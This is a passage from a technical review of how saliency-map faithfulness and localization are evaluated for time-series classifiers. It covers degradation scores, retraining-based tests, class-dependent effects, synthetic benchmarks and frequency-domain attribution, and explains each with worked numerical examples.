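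DS cancels the effect of a distribution shift only if the shift is about equally strong in both runs, and it often isn't. Replacing a measurement of 0.05 with zero hardly changes a series, but replacing one of 2.5 may create a large spike. A map that ranks measurements by their absolute size therefore makes the series far more unusual in the MoRF run than in the LeRF run. Such a map can get a positive DS for that reason alone, even if it contains no information about the network. The same effect may inflate the DS of methods that multiply the gradient by the input.

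The DS also depends on how many points are replaced. If the replacement is a fixed value, both runs produce the same series once every point is replaced, so the gap between the curves is zero at the end. A DS computed over the whole series includes the small gaps near the end and will often be lower than one that stops halfway. DS values are comparable only if the researchers stopped at the same fraction of points.

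Some researchers rescale the probabilities first. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram* (2022) sets the probability for the original heart trace to 1 and for the fully perturbed trace to 0. It replaces each window with the window's own mean, which removes the details of the wave but keeps the typical shape of the signal. Rescaling makes confident and unconfident predictions easier to compare, but it can reverse the score's sign when the replacement supports the class. In the quiet recording, replacing all four measurements with zero raises the probability from 0.881 to 0.953. Rescaling this recording by itself would divide its DS by 0.881 - 0.953 = -0.072, changing the correct map's score from 0.038 to about -0.53.

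### Giving more weight to early differences

DS doesn't depend on where along the curves the gap occurs. Suppose the gaps after four successive replacements are 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0 for one map and 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.6 for another. Both maps have a DS of 0.25, although only the first ranks the most influential points highest.

In 2022, Šimić and colleagues proposed the Decaying Degradation Score, a version that gives early differences more weight because, they argue, these better indicate whether the ranking is right. Baer and colleagues describe the weighting as cubic. With invented weights that fall off in this way (1, 0.42, 0.13 and 0.02), the weighted average is about 0.49 for the first map and 0.04 for the second.

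When the network has a backup copy of a pattern, the gap appears only after both copies are gone. This lowers a correct map's weighted score more than its plain DS.

Šimić's group pairs the weighted score with the Perturbation Effect Size, which measures how consistently a method separates important from unimportant points across a dataset. This second score would show when a high average comes from a few recordings with very large gaps. Their 2025 article combines the two scores into a single index.

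### Retraining on altered data

Another remedy is to train on the altered series, so that they are no longer off-distribution. Hooker and colleagues proposed this for images in 2019 as ROAR ("remove and retrain"). For each saliency method, ROAR replaces the part of every training and test input that the method ranks most relevant, trains a new network on the altered data, and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls further than after random replacement, the method found informative parts of the input.

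ROAR takes a lot of computation, since seven methods and five fractions of replaced points would require 35 newly trained networks, plus those for the random baseline. More importantly, it tests these new networks rather than the original one. If a series contains two copies of a pattern, the original network might use only the first, and a faithful map would mark only that one. Once ROAR replaces the first copy, the new network can learn to use the second, so its accuracy stays high and the faithful map gets a poor score.

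Retraining can also create new evidence. If the maps mark the beginning of the series for one class and the end for the other, the position of the replaced stretch reveals the class. The new network can learn this and stay accurate even though the replacement removed everything the original network used.

Turbé and colleagues (2023) need to train each network only once. Their method, InterpretTime, replaces relevant points with random values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They also add this kind of noise to the training data, so the network has seen such values before the test. If people will use this same network, the test applies to the real model. The method doesn't help with a network already trained without noise, because retraining it with noise would give a different network, which may rely on different inputs.

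Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2024), in *Improving the Evaluation and Actionability of Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series*, ran InterpretTime on four classifiers without adding noise to the training data, so that it would also work for pre-trained models. On a synthetic dataset with two classes, all four classifiers came to predict the negative class for every series as the noise increased, and the saliency methods' scores became almost equal. For a ResNet, a convolutional network with skip connections, nine saliency methods scored between 0.367 and 0.380, and a random map scored 0.371. Serramazza and colleagues could not reproduce the results of Turbé and colleagues, but they had left out the training noise, which is meant to prevent this problem. Their experiment is therefore better evidence of what goes wrong without that step than of a flaw in the full procedure.

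### Averaging over several replacements

Serramazza and colleagues keep the original classifier and use up to six kinds of replacement: zero, two kinds of mean and three kinds of random noise. They discard any replacement for which the methods do not beat a random map by at least 15%, and average the scores for the rest. On the synthetic data, only zero and the two means remained. The nine methods now scored between 0.328 and 0.607 on the ResNet, and the random map scored 0.321.

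The extra computation is a few more runs of the same network, which is small compared with retraining. But the 15% rule, which Serramazza and colleagues chose by experiment, assumes that any failure to beat chance is caused by the replacement. If all the maps were bad, the rule would discard every replacement, or keep only those that happened to favour one of the methods.

Averaging also helps less when the replacement values are similar. For the synthetic data, the standard deviation of the scores under zero and the two means exceeded 0.01 in only one case. If zero counts as evidence for a class, the two means probably do as well, and averaging the three does not remove the bias.

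Different replacement values can change which method scores highest. Serramazza and colleagues tested a transformer on recordings of people doing an overhead press. With standard normal noise, SHAP had the highest score. When they matched the noise to each time step's own mean and spread, the best method was Feature Permutation, which shuffles a feature's values between recordings. When they matched it to the mean and spread of the whole dataset, the best was Feature Ablation, which replaces a feature with a fixed value. Each of these three methods beat the random map by far more than 15% in at least two of the settings, so the threshold alone was not enough to decide which result to believe. Serramazza and colleagues consider the choice of replacement an open problem that averaging reduces but does not solve.

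Nguyen, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2024), in *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification*, average over classifiers as well. They use four kinds of replacement and a committee of "referee" classifiers, trained separately on the original data. A map gets a high score if replacing the points it marks lowers the referees' accuracy. They aim to recommend a saliency method for a dataset without depending on the quirks of one classifier.

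This is therefore a different test from faithfulness. Suppose one network has learned a shortcut, such as a faulty sensor's brief dropout at the start of each recording, and a map correctly marks the dropout. If the referees don't use the shortcut, replacing those steps hardly affects their accuracy, and the map gets a low score. An engineer who selected maps by this score would discard the one most useful for debugging that network.

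Šimić and colleagues also average over replacements, but they weight each one by how well it suits the dataset and the network. None of the 23 they tried was best for every combination of dataset and network. Their method leaves the original network unchanged but needs more computation. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* uses adversarial perturbations of images instead of replacing pixels. This also leaves the network unchanged, but a change designed to fool a network may reveal a weakness at some point in the input rather than what the network normally relies on there.

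### Different scores for different classes

The loud and quiet recordings got very different scores for equally correct maps. Baer and colleagues looked for this effect in real data. They trained two convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, on the UCR datasets FordA, FordB, ElectricDevices and Wafer, which has two classes and 152 steps per series. InceptionTime had both the lowest test accuracy, 70% on ElectricDevices, and the highest, 99.8% on Wafer.

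Baer and colleagues computed maps with Gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Occlusion and GradientSHAP, which averages gradients at random points between the input and a set of baselines. The maps explained the predicted class for 300 test recordings per class. They then replaced points in steps of 2%, up to half the series, in both orders, using six established replacement strategies and nine constants from -2 to 2.

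The same maps could seem useful with one replacement value and seem to rank the points backwards with another. For InceptionTime on Wafer, Occlusion had an average DS of 0.28 when the replacement was zero and -0.20 when it was Gaussian noise.

Splitting the scores by class revealed the class-dependent effect the researchers were looking for. On FordB with InceptionTime, recordings of class 1 often had clearly positive scores for Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and Occlusion. The scores for class 0 clustered tightly around zero. For Occlusion, this was true of all six established strategies.

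### The class-adjusted score

To make such differences visible in a single number, Baer and colleagues subtract a penalty from the average DS:

$$\text{DS}_c = \overline{\text{DS}} - \alpha\Delta, \qquad \Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|\overline{\text{DS}}_1 - \overline{\text{DS}}_0\big|$$

Here $\overline{\text{DS}}$ is the average over all recordings, $\overline{\text{DS}}_1$ and $\overline{\text{DS}}_0$ are the averages for the two classes, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. Baer and colleagues use $\alpha = 1$. With more than two classes, $\Delta$ is half the average difference over all pairs of classes.

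In their example, the average DS is 1 for one class and 0 for the other. The overall average of 0.5 looks moderately good, but the penalty is also 0.5, so the adjusted score is 0.

When two classes have equally many recordings and $\alpha$ is 1, the adjusted score is simply the lower of the two class averages. This makes it possible to work out roughly how each class scored from the published numbers, assuming that Baer and colleagues grouped the recordings by their true class. These are the results for Occlusion on InceptionTime, with zero as the replacement:

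| Dataset | Average DS | Class-adjusted DS | Implied DS of the two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | 0.205 | -0.001 | 0.00 and 0.41 |
| FordB | 0.103 | 0.015 | 0.02 and 0.19 |
| Wafer | 0.278 | 0.016 | 0.02 and 0.54 |
| ElectricDevices | 0.269 | 0.162 | (seven classes) |

On the three datasets with two classes, nearly all of the score comes from one class. Baer and colleagues say the adjustment generally affects Wafer less than the Ford datasets, but Wafer's high Occlusion score also falls almost to zero.

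The scores probably differ between classes because the test is insensitive to one of them, not because the maps for that class are worse. On FordA, with the same network and replacement, the implied score of one class is within 0.005 of zero for all five methods, while the score of the other class ranges from -0.20 for Gradient to 0.41 for Occlusion. If the test were sensitive to both classes, good and bad maps would probably not all score near zero for one of them. Baer and colleagues attribute the effect to biases in the classifiers, which associate certain replacement values with certain classes. A direct check would be to give each network a flat line at the replacement value and see which class it predicts.

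A low adjusted score therefore shouldn't count against the saliency method by default. In the example of the loud and quiet recordings, both maps are correct, but subtracting the penalty of 0.248 from the average DS of 0.286 leaves an adjusted score of only 0.038. A large penalty is better read as a sign that the replacement value does not suit one of the classes.

### Constants from -2 to 2

The nine constants show how much the adjusted score depends on one arbitrary number. These are the class-adjusted scores of Occlusion on InceptionTime for seven of them:

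| Dataset | -2 | -1 | -0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | -0.08 | -0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| FordB | -0.06 | -0.08 | -0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Wafer | -0.37 | -0.34 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| ElectricDevices | -0.11 | -0.02 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The maps are the same in every column. On Wafer, replacing points with -1 makes the maps of one class look reversed, while replacing them with 1 does not. Baer and colleagues suggest that such failures can occur when the replacement value resembles what the network associates with a class, so putting it at the important steps strengthens the prediction instead of weakening it. Negative constants mostly gave negative adjusted scores, but the scores for SmoothGrad and GradientSHAP stayed positive on ElectricDevices with InceptionTime.

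On FordA and FordB, a replacement value of 0.5 often worked slightly better than zero. Occlusion never gained more than about 0.02. The largest gains only brought clearly negative scores closer to zero. With InceptionTime, Gradient rose from -0.20 to -0.04 on FordA, and SmoothGrad rose from -0.13 to -0.02 on FordB. No constant gave a clearly positive adjusted score on either dataset, and even the best one left the score of at least one class close to zero.

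### Class balance and the limits of the penalty

If the test is sensitive to only one class, the average DS also depends on how common that class is. For Occlusion on the ResNet for Wafer, replacing points with the mean of a short stretch gave an average DS of 0.329 and an adjusted score of 0.038, which implies class scores of about 0.62 and 0.04. Baer and colleagues sampled the classes equally, but 89% of Wafer's test recordings belong to one class. With the same maps and network, the average over the full test set would be about 0.56 if the higher-scoring class is the common one and 0.10 if it is the rare one.

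With many classes, the penalty can be small even when one class fails completely. Suppose six of seven equally common classes have a DS of 0.3 and the seventh has 0. The average is 0.257 and the penalty only 0.043, so the adjusted score is still 0.214. Baer and colleagues warn that averaging over pairs may understate the effect on ElectricDevices for a similar reason. Listing the score of each class avoids the problem and requires no extra runs of the network.

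Baer and colleagues recommend such a breakdown, along with replacements that push predictions towards different classes. They tested four datasets and two architectures, and they note that the patterns may partly reflect their set-up. For FordB, a constant may never work for class 0 if the network recognizes class 1 by some vibration and treats its absence as class 0, since a flat stretch contains no vibration. Replacing the marked stretch with the same time steps from a recording of the other class could supply the missing vibration. The inserted values would also be realistic, apart from possible jumps at the two ends.

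## Whether a faithful map finds the features that separate the classes

In recorded data, nobody knows exactly which measurements separate the classes, so researchers who want to check whether a map highlights the right ones make their own data. They generate noise, add a class-dependent pattern at chosen time steps and channels, and train a network to tell the classes apart. They can then compare the map's highest-ranked points with the points where they added the pattern.

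The usual measures are precision, the share of the map's marked points that belong to the pattern, and recall, the share of the pattern's points that the map marks. If the pattern covers 20 points and the map marks 10, of which 8 are in the pattern, precision is 0.8 and recall is 0.4.

A low score counts against the map only if the network learned the whole pattern. Suppose we plant the same pattern in two channels, and the network reaches 99% accuracy using only the first. A correct map marks only the first channel and gets a recall of 0.5, while a map that wrongly marks both gets a recall of 1. High accuracy doesn't show which channel the network uses, because either is enough. We could find out by erasing the pattern from one channel at a time. Accuracy would fall to chance if we erased it from the first channel and stay at 99% if we erased it from the second.

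### The right time but the wrong channel

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) built 70 synthetic datasets for *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* by combining ten arrangements of the pattern that separates the classes with seven kinds of background noise. Each series has 50 channels and 50 steps. In the simplest arrangement, they added 1 to a block of points in the middle for the positive class and subtracted 1 for the negative class. In others, the block moves from series to series, shrinks to less than 10% of the points, or covers only a few steps or channels. In two arrangements, the class depends on the block's position instead of its value. They also used pictures of handwritten digits, treating one axis as time.

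They trained a recurrent network (LSTM), an LSTM with attention, a Temporal Convolutional Network (TCN) and a transformer, and applied ten saliency methods to each. They reported results only for networks with accuracy above 95%.

Because a few points often have most of a map's relevance, they weight precision and recall by relevance. If $U$ is the set of marked points and $F$ the set of planted ones, then

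$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_{U \cap F} r_t^i}{\sum_{U} r_t^i}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_{U \cap F} r_t^i}{\sum_{F} r_t^i}$$

The weighting makes a high recall easier to achieve. Suppose a map gives one of ten planted points a relevance of 1 and every other point 0. Its ordinary recall is 0.1, but its weighted recall is 1, because the nine points it misses have zero relevance and therefore zero weight.

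The methods often found the right time steps but marked nearly all the channels at those steps, including those that contained only noise, so recall across channels was very high and precision very low. The scores depended more on the network than on the saliency method. When Ismail and colleagues masked the marked points, the methods were hardly distinguishable from a random ranking for the LSTM.

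Masking also showed that a method can identify points that influence the model without accurately locating the features that separate the classes. In most cases, the methods whose top-ranked points lowered accuracy fastest had the lowest precision and recall. Ismail and colleagues tried to rule out a distribution shift by replacing points with new draws from the background noise. That is a milder change than inserting zeros, but a block with half its points erased still doesn't occur in the training data.

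They suspect that the methods fail when the input has both a time dimension and multiple channels. An ordinary image network, given the whole series as a picture, produced maps that separated the channels. The TCN's maps of the digits were also readable when they put all 784 pixels in one channel, but became hard to interpret when they split the pixels into two channels of 392 steps. They do not identify the mechanism.

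The networks may be partly at fault. A TCN filter takes all channels as input at once, and training does not necessarily reduce the weights on the noise channels to zero. If those weights stay nonzero, the network responds to noise in those channels, and a map that marks them is faithful to the network. Those marks would still count as the saliency method's errors in the precision score.

### Rescaling by time step and channel

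Ismail and colleagues propose a remedy called Temporal Saliency Rescaling (TSR), which works on top of any saliency method. It sets all channels at step $t$ to zero, recomputes the map, and adds up how much the relevances change:

$$\Delta_t = \sum_{i,s} \big| M^c(X)_s^i - M^c(X_{\setminus t})_s^i \big|$$

where $X_{\setminus t}$ is the series without step $t$. For the steps where $\Delta_t$ exceeds a threshold, it does the same with one channel at a time. The new relevance of a point is the product of its step's change and its channel's change.

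On the TCN, TSR raised the area under the precision-recall curve for Gradient from 0.225 to 0.335 with a moving block and from 0.331 to 0.399 with a fixed block. Masking the points that TSR ranked highest also lowered the network's accuracy faster, most clearly with the moving block. So the TSR maps matched the planted positions better and were also better at finding points that this network's accuracy depended on.

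The method can take a lot of computation. With 50 steps and 50 channels, it requires 50 extra maps for the steps and up to 2,500 for the channels. A variant that masks each step and each whole channel once needs only 100 extra maps. Neither SmoothGrad nor GradientSHAP clearly improved.

TSR also changes what the relevances mean. If a network multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, its Gradient map consists of these weights and is the same for every input. Masking a step never changes this map, so Gradient with TSR would give every point a relevance of zero, although the original map was correct.

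### Location scores and degradation scores disagree

Baer's group planted patterns in series with one channel and 150 steps to find out why scores differ between classes. Their article, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, compares a location score with the degradation score (DS), which contrasts the effect of replacing the most relevant points first with that of replacing the least relevant points first.

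They used four shapes: a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave and a rising trend. They made two datasets for each shape, eight in total. In one, the classes differ in amplitude (1 for class 0 and 2 for class 1, both lasting 60 steps). In the other, the classes differ in length (30 steps for class 0 and 60 for class 1, both with amplitude 2). The pattern starts at a random step, so its position does not reveal the class. They trained a ResNet and an InceptionTime network on each dataset and computed maps with Gradient, Integrated Gradients and Occlusion.

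Their location score is the area under the precision-recall curve, AUC-PR, rescaled so that a random map scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1:

$$\text{AUC-PR}' = \frac{\text{AUC-PR} - p}{1 - p}$$

Here $p$ is the share of steps that the pattern covers. Without the rescaling, longer patterns would score higher by chance.

The location score was higher for class 1, which has the stronger or longer pattern, in seven of the eight datasets, but the degradation score was higher for class 0 in six. Rank correlations between the two scores, calculated for each dataset and class, ranged from -0.18 to 0.291. Baer and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot rely on perturbation to determine whether a map marks the discriminative region.

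These counts average over both networks, and the published scores for each network look different. The following values are averages over the three saliency methods and, for DS, over replacement with zero and with noise:

| Dataset and network | Location, class 0 | Location, class 1 | DS, class 0 | DS, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine, amplitude: ResNet | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Sine, amplitude: InceptionTime | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
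| Trend, amplitude: ResNet | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.43 | -0.04 |
| Trend, amplitude: InceptionTime | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Sine, length: ResNet | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.56 | -0.01 |
| Sine, length: InceptionTime | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.34 |

With the ResNet, DS favours class 0 for every pulse, sine and trend dataset. With InceptionTime, it favours class 1 in five of the eight datasets, and in those five the location score does too. Much of the reported contradiction between classes therefore comes from the ResNet. The replacement values may push the ResNet's predictions towards class 1, which would move that class's DS towards zero for any map. Baer and colleagues did not test this, and it would not explain the weak correlations within each class.

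Baer and colleagues replace as many time steps as the pattern covers. In the datasets whose classes differ in pattern length, that is 30 steps for class 0 and 60 for class 1, so the two classes' degradation scores are based on different numbers of replacements.

### Networks that use only the edges

Baer and colleagues report that both scores were relatively low for level shifts. They suggest that the saliency methods concentrate on the change points, where the level jumps, rather than on the long flat stretch in between, and that models may legitimately rely on these few points instead of the whole planted pattern.

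A map can represent the network correctly and still get a low location score. In an invented example, a level shift covers 60 of 150 steps, and a network detects it from just two steps at each end of the shift. A correct map ranks these four steps first and leaves the others in random order. Its AUC-PR is about 0.48, compared with 0.4 for a random map, so its rescaled location score is only about 0.14.

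The network may also use evidence outside the planted pattern. Baer and colleagues standardized their series before training. If they standardized each series separately, they also rescaled its background noise. For the level shifts that differ in amplitude, the noise outside the pattern would have a standard deviation of about 0.90 in class 0 and 0.71 in class 1, because a larger shift increases the standard deviation by which the series is divided. A network could then tell the classes apart partly by the level of background noise. A map that marked the background would get a poor location score even if the network had used it.

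A direct check is to train a network on the background alone, with the planted stretch cut out. If the network still beats chance, the planted positions are not the only ones a saliency map could correctly highlight.

### Features that have no position in time

In these experiments, the pattern lies within a stretch of time, but a frequency may run through the whole series. Rezaei and Liu (2024) point out in *Explanation Space* that features such as a dominant frequency are hard to show in the time domain. They add that most saliency methods need a baseline value to represent the absence of a feature, and that this value is not well defined for time series. A sine wave, for example, passes through zero twice in every cycle, so a single zero does not mean that the wave is absent.

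Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023), in *What about the Latent Space?*, call such properties latent features. They generated ten synthetic datasets. In four, the class depends on a shapelet, a short characteristic shape that covers a fifth of the series. In the other six, it depends on the frequency, phase shift or amplitude of the dominant sine wave. Each of these three properties has one dataset of simple waves and one that mixes ten sine waves.

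They trained six classifiers and applied Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and Kernel SHAP. They also used one classifier's attention weights. The maps were not interpretable when the class depended on a latent feature. They called this failure systematic in an earlier workshop paper, *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series*.

Poorly trained networks do not explain this failure. A plain convolutional network had learned the latent features well. It classified 96% of the series correctly when the class depended on frequency or phase and 99.8% when it depended on amplitude, but only 62% when it depended on a shapelet. The LSTM got only 52% right on phase shift, close to chance. It had learned almost nothing about phase, so no map of that network could have shown phase correctly.

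Schröder and colleagues take a map that highlights one segment as a sign that the network relies on a shapelet. If the map is unreadable, they recommend a counterfactual explanation, which shows a similar series that the network assigns to the other class. For a phase shift, the wave in the counterfactual would peak earlier or later than the wave in the original series, and a reader could see the difference at once. They also suggest extracting the latent features first and training a classifier on them. Each relevance score then applies to a feature such as a frequency, but the map explains the new classifier, not the original one.

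They also suggest changing the sanity score for time series by keeping only the part of SSIM that compares structure. By that measure, two windows with the same shape count as identical even if one has half the height. They hypothesize that this change would remove much of the score's dependence on scaling.

### Computing relevance for frequencies

It is also possible to keep the original network and change the units that receive relevance. Kechris and colleagues do this with Cross-domain Integrated Gradients, the method that marked the right frequencies in their hand-built network of two filters. It uses a transform $T$ that has an inverse, such as the Fourier transform, which splits a series into frequencies. Let $z = T(X)$ be the components of the series and $\hat{z} = T(\hat{X})$ those of the baseline. The network's output $f$ can be written as a function of the components, and the relevance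 of component $k$ is

$$r_k = (z_k - \hat{z}_k) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(T^{-1}(z))}{\partial z_k}\bigg|_{\hat{z} + s(z - \hat{z})} ds$$

This is ordinary Integrated Gradients with components in place of time steps. Fourier components are complex numbers, so Kechris and colleagues derive a version for those too, and completeness still holds.

The relevance can be calculated exactly for a small network with one filter, a ReLU and an average over time, when the input is a single wave of amplitude $a$. If the filter multiplies the wave's amplitude by $b$, the output is $ab/\pi$, and the method assigns all of it to the wave's frequency. For example, an amplitude of 2 and a filter gain of 0.5 give a relevance of about 0.32.

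They then applied the method to a trained network that estimates heart rate from an optical sensor on the wrist. Movement also produces oscillations in the signal, so they checked whether the network relies on the heartbeat. In one recording, where the estimate was off by less than one beat per minute, the map marked the heart's frequency and twice that frequency. In another, where the error was about 27 beats per minute, it marked frequencies unrelated to the heart. An engineer could use this map to learn why the second estimate was wrong, which the time-domain map did not show.

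To test faithfulness, Kechris and colleagues deleted the features with the highest relevance and measured how far the estimate moved, in beats per minute, averaged over 15 people:

| Features deleted | Top 3% | Top 25% | Top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies, by frequency map | 66.39 | 133.56 | 127.13 |
| Time steps, by time map | 10.13 | 50.86 | 104.84 |
| Frequencies, at random | 8.53 | 37.03 | 68.34 |

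The gap between 66.39 and 8.53 is good evidence for the frequency map, because both numbers come from deleting equally many frequencies. The gap between 66.39 and 10.13 is harder to interpret. In a window of 256 measurements, 3% is eight time steps, and deleting them leaves most of every heartbeat in place, whereas deleting the heart's frequency removes that oscillation from the whole window. The time map might therefore score far lower even if it ranked the time steps as well as possible. A comparison with deleting random time steps would help to settle this, but the published results do not include one.

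Keeping only the top 3% gave a similar ranking. The estimate changed by 37.98 beats per minute with the best frequencies, 94.58 with the best time steps and 123.71 with random frequencies, so even the best frequencies did not preserve the estimate well.

Temporal Importance and Temporal Sub-sequences also replace time steps, so if a network relies on a frequency, every time-domain map may score low on both.

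The right transform depends on the task. For a network that detects epileptic seizures, Kechris and colleagues split the brain recording into statistically independent sources. Deleting the source with the highest relevance changed the seizure probability by 0.18 on average, compared with 0.008 for a random source. On the Wafer dataset, Fourier components scored better on a faithfulness measure than cepstral components, which come from the logarithm of the spectrum, but the reverse was true on a dataset of epilepsy recordings. Kechris and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen transform can produce maps that look clean but are misleading.

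### Direct and mediated influence

Neighbouring measurements are usually correlated, which makes it harder to say what the correct map is. Suppose yesterday's temperature is $x_1$, today's is $x_2 = 0.8x_1 + \varepsilon$ with independent noise $\varepsilon$, and a network forecasts tomorrow's temperature as $f_1 = x_2$. The network ignores $x_1$, and only $x_2$ influences the forecast directly. But $x_1$ still partly predicts the forecast, because it has a mediated influence through $x_2$.

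The July 2026 preprint *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* argues that standard saliency methods mix the two. It defines marginal influence as the average size of the shift in the expected forecast when one input becomes known. For $f_1$, the influence of $x_1$ is 0.8 times the average distance of $x_1$ from its mean. A second network, $f_2 = x_2 - 1.6x_1$, does use $x_1$, but its expected forecast shifts by $0.8 - 1.6 = -0.8$ for each degree, so the marginal influence is the same. No threshold on this measure can therefore separate the network that uses yesterday's temperature from the one that ignores it.

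The preprint proposes an alternative, DAG-faithfulness, named after directed acyclic graphs (networks of arrows without loops). It defines a graph in which an arrow runs from an input to a forecast if the two remain statistically dependent once all the other inputs and forecasts are known. A second graph is built from the explanation, for instance by drawing an arrow wherever relevance exceeds a threshold. The explanation is DAG-faithful if both graphs imply the same conditional independencies.

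The preprint reduces this to two conditions. An input must get no relevance if, given the other inputs, it is independent of the forecast. Two networks that agree on all realistic data must get the same relevances, even if they differ on other data.

The second condition conflicts with what faithfulness means in perturbation tests. Suppose today's temperature $x_2$ is always exactly $0.8x_1$, and compare $f_1 = x_2$ with $f_3 = x_2 + 2(x_2 - 0.8x_1)$. The term in brackets is always zero on real data, so the two networks make identical forecasts, and the preprint's condition requires that $x_1$ get no relevance in either. But raising $x_1$ alone by one degree lowers the forecast of $f_3$ by 1.6 degrees. An engineer worried about a faulty sensor would want to know this, because a fault could break the relation between the two temperatures.

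The definition also works poorly when inputs determine each other exactly. Once $x_1$ is known, $x_2$ is known too, so by the same rule $x_2$ has no arrow to the forecast either. The graph would be empty, although the forecast is a copy of $x_2$. The preprint still draws an arrow from $x_2$.

The preprint's experiments only partly support its claim about mediated influence. For a network that ignores the first input, as $f_1$ does, Kernel SHAP, Gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad all correctly gave that input a relevance of 0.00. This contradicts the preprint's proof sketch, which states that both the marginal and the conditional variant of SHAP would give it a nonzero relevance. The argument works for Shapley values that average over inputs matching the known ones, but not for those that insert reference values. ShapTime, an adaptation of SHAP to time series, did make the predicted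 error, giving the input a score of 1.27.

Most methods failed on a network like $f_3$ because they gave the first input some relevance. This is a mistake only if one accepts the second condition. FIT and WinIT, which replace an input with realistic values given the others, passed that case but missed the direct influence in a network like $f_2$. Dynamask, which learns a mask over the series, counted as correct on all three networks, but it detected the direct influence with a score of only 0.01.

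All three networks are formulas with two inputs, and the preprint does not test any trained networks. It studies explanations that are averaged over a whole dataset for forecasting models, so its results do not directly apply to a map of one classified recording. It also does not settle how to build a method that is DAG-faithful in general.

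## How saliency methods score on time-series models

Löffler and colleagues computed both faithfulness and sanity scores for the same maps, so their results show whether methods that do well on one also do well on the other. They trained two convolutional networks, a Fully Convolutional Network (FCN) and a Temporal Convolutional Network (TCN), on each of six datasets and applied nine saliency methods to them. The datasets were FordA, FordB, ElectricDevices, GunPointAgeSpan (hand movements), MelbournePedestrian (counts of passers-by) and NATOPS (arm signals for directing aircraft). Only NATOPS has several channels. Average test accuracy ranged from 67% for the FCN on ElectricDevices to 96% for the TCN on GunPointAgeSpan.

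The table below summarizes how they describe each method across these experiments. Besides sanity and Temporal Importance (TI), it includes robustness (small changes to the input barely change the map) and stability (recordings of the same class get similar maps). A dash means they do not single out the method on that score.

| Method | Sanity | TI | Robustness | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
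| Gradient | high | average | low | – |
| Integrated Gradients | high | below average | – | high |
| LIME | high | average | low | low |
| Kernel SHAP | high | average | high | low |
| SmoothGrad | – | average | low | low |
| GradCAM | – | highest | high | – |
| Guided GradCAM | low | above average | high | high |
| Guided Backpropagation | low | average | – | – |
| LRP | low | average | high | – |

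No method is in the top group on both sanity and TI. The two methods with the highest TI scores did comparatively badly on Temporal Sub-sequences (TS), so no method is best on both faithfulness scores.

Löffler and colleagues suggest that GradCAM scores best on TI because it captures higher-level features, and they suspect that Integrated Gradients scores badly because of its user-defined baseline. The second explanation is doubtful. Their baseline is zero, which in normalized data is close to the means that TI inserts, so the method and the test remove a measurement in nearly the same way. This should help Integrated Gradients.

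### Dataset and architecture

The dataset had a large effect on all the scores. The methods got their worst TI scores on NATOPS, perhaps because its features extend over several channels and the test did not replace all of them. The TS scores for FordA and NATOPS were very low and hardly varied. A cut-off that separates good maps from bad ones on one dataset may therefore be useless on another.

To compare methods fairly, Löffler and colleagues also rescaled the scores on each dataset to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The ranking of the methods stayed much the same, but rescaling hides how large the differences are. If three methods have TS scores of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 on one dataset and 0.6, 0.3 and 0 on another, their rescaled scores are 1.22, 0 and -1.22 on both, even though all three practically failed on the first dataset.

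The choice between the FCN and the TCN made little difference, though the TCN tended to score slightly higher on TI and the FCN on TS. Löffler and colleagues suggest that the TCN has more capacity and learns more diverse features, while the FCN learns fewer, more clustered and less predictive ones. The accuracies only partly fit this explanation, since the TCN was more accurate on four datasets but the FCN was more accurate on MelbournePedestrian (91% against 88%) and NATOPS (96% against 90%).

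The small difference also reflects which networks Löffler and colleagues compared. Both networks slide filters along the series and pool the results before classifying. The researchers left out simpler networks and LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, because in preliminary tests the maps were noisy or the relevance vanished. Ismail and colleagues, who included recurrent networks and transformers, found that their scores depended more on the network than on the saliency method.

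A separate experiment on recordings from an electric screwdriver supports the same conclusion. The task was segmentation, in which the network assigns a class to every time step. Löffler and colleagues trained a convolutional network called U-Time and a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the series in both directions. The LSTM was slightly more accurate (85% against 83%), but none of the saliency methods compatible with it produced satisfactory maps.

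Localization, the score reported for the segmentation task, measures the extent to which high relevance falls within the labelled segment. GradCAM clearly scored best on U-Time. However, the score is a form of recall, so relevance outside the segment doesn't lower it, which benefits GradCAM's smooth, wide maps. A map with the same relevance at every step would get the highest score possible for U-Time.

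### Regularization

Regularization is any change to training meant to reduce overfitting. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. Weight decay penalizes large weights, either by their absolute values ($\ell_1$), which pushes many to zero, or by their squares ($\ell_2$), which shrinks them more evenly. Löffler and colleagues trained the FCN with different strengths of each on FordA, FordB and NATOPS, and averaged the results over two random seeds.

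A small amount of dropout gave better TI scores than weight decay on all three datasets. For TS the pattern reversed, with $\ell_1$ helping on all three datasets and $\ell_2$ on FordA and FordB. These differences appeared even between networks of similar accuracy, such as those on FordA, whose accuracies were within about 1% of each other. The article nevertheless calls the overall influence of regularization inconsistent, and with only two seeds it is hard to separate an effect from chance.

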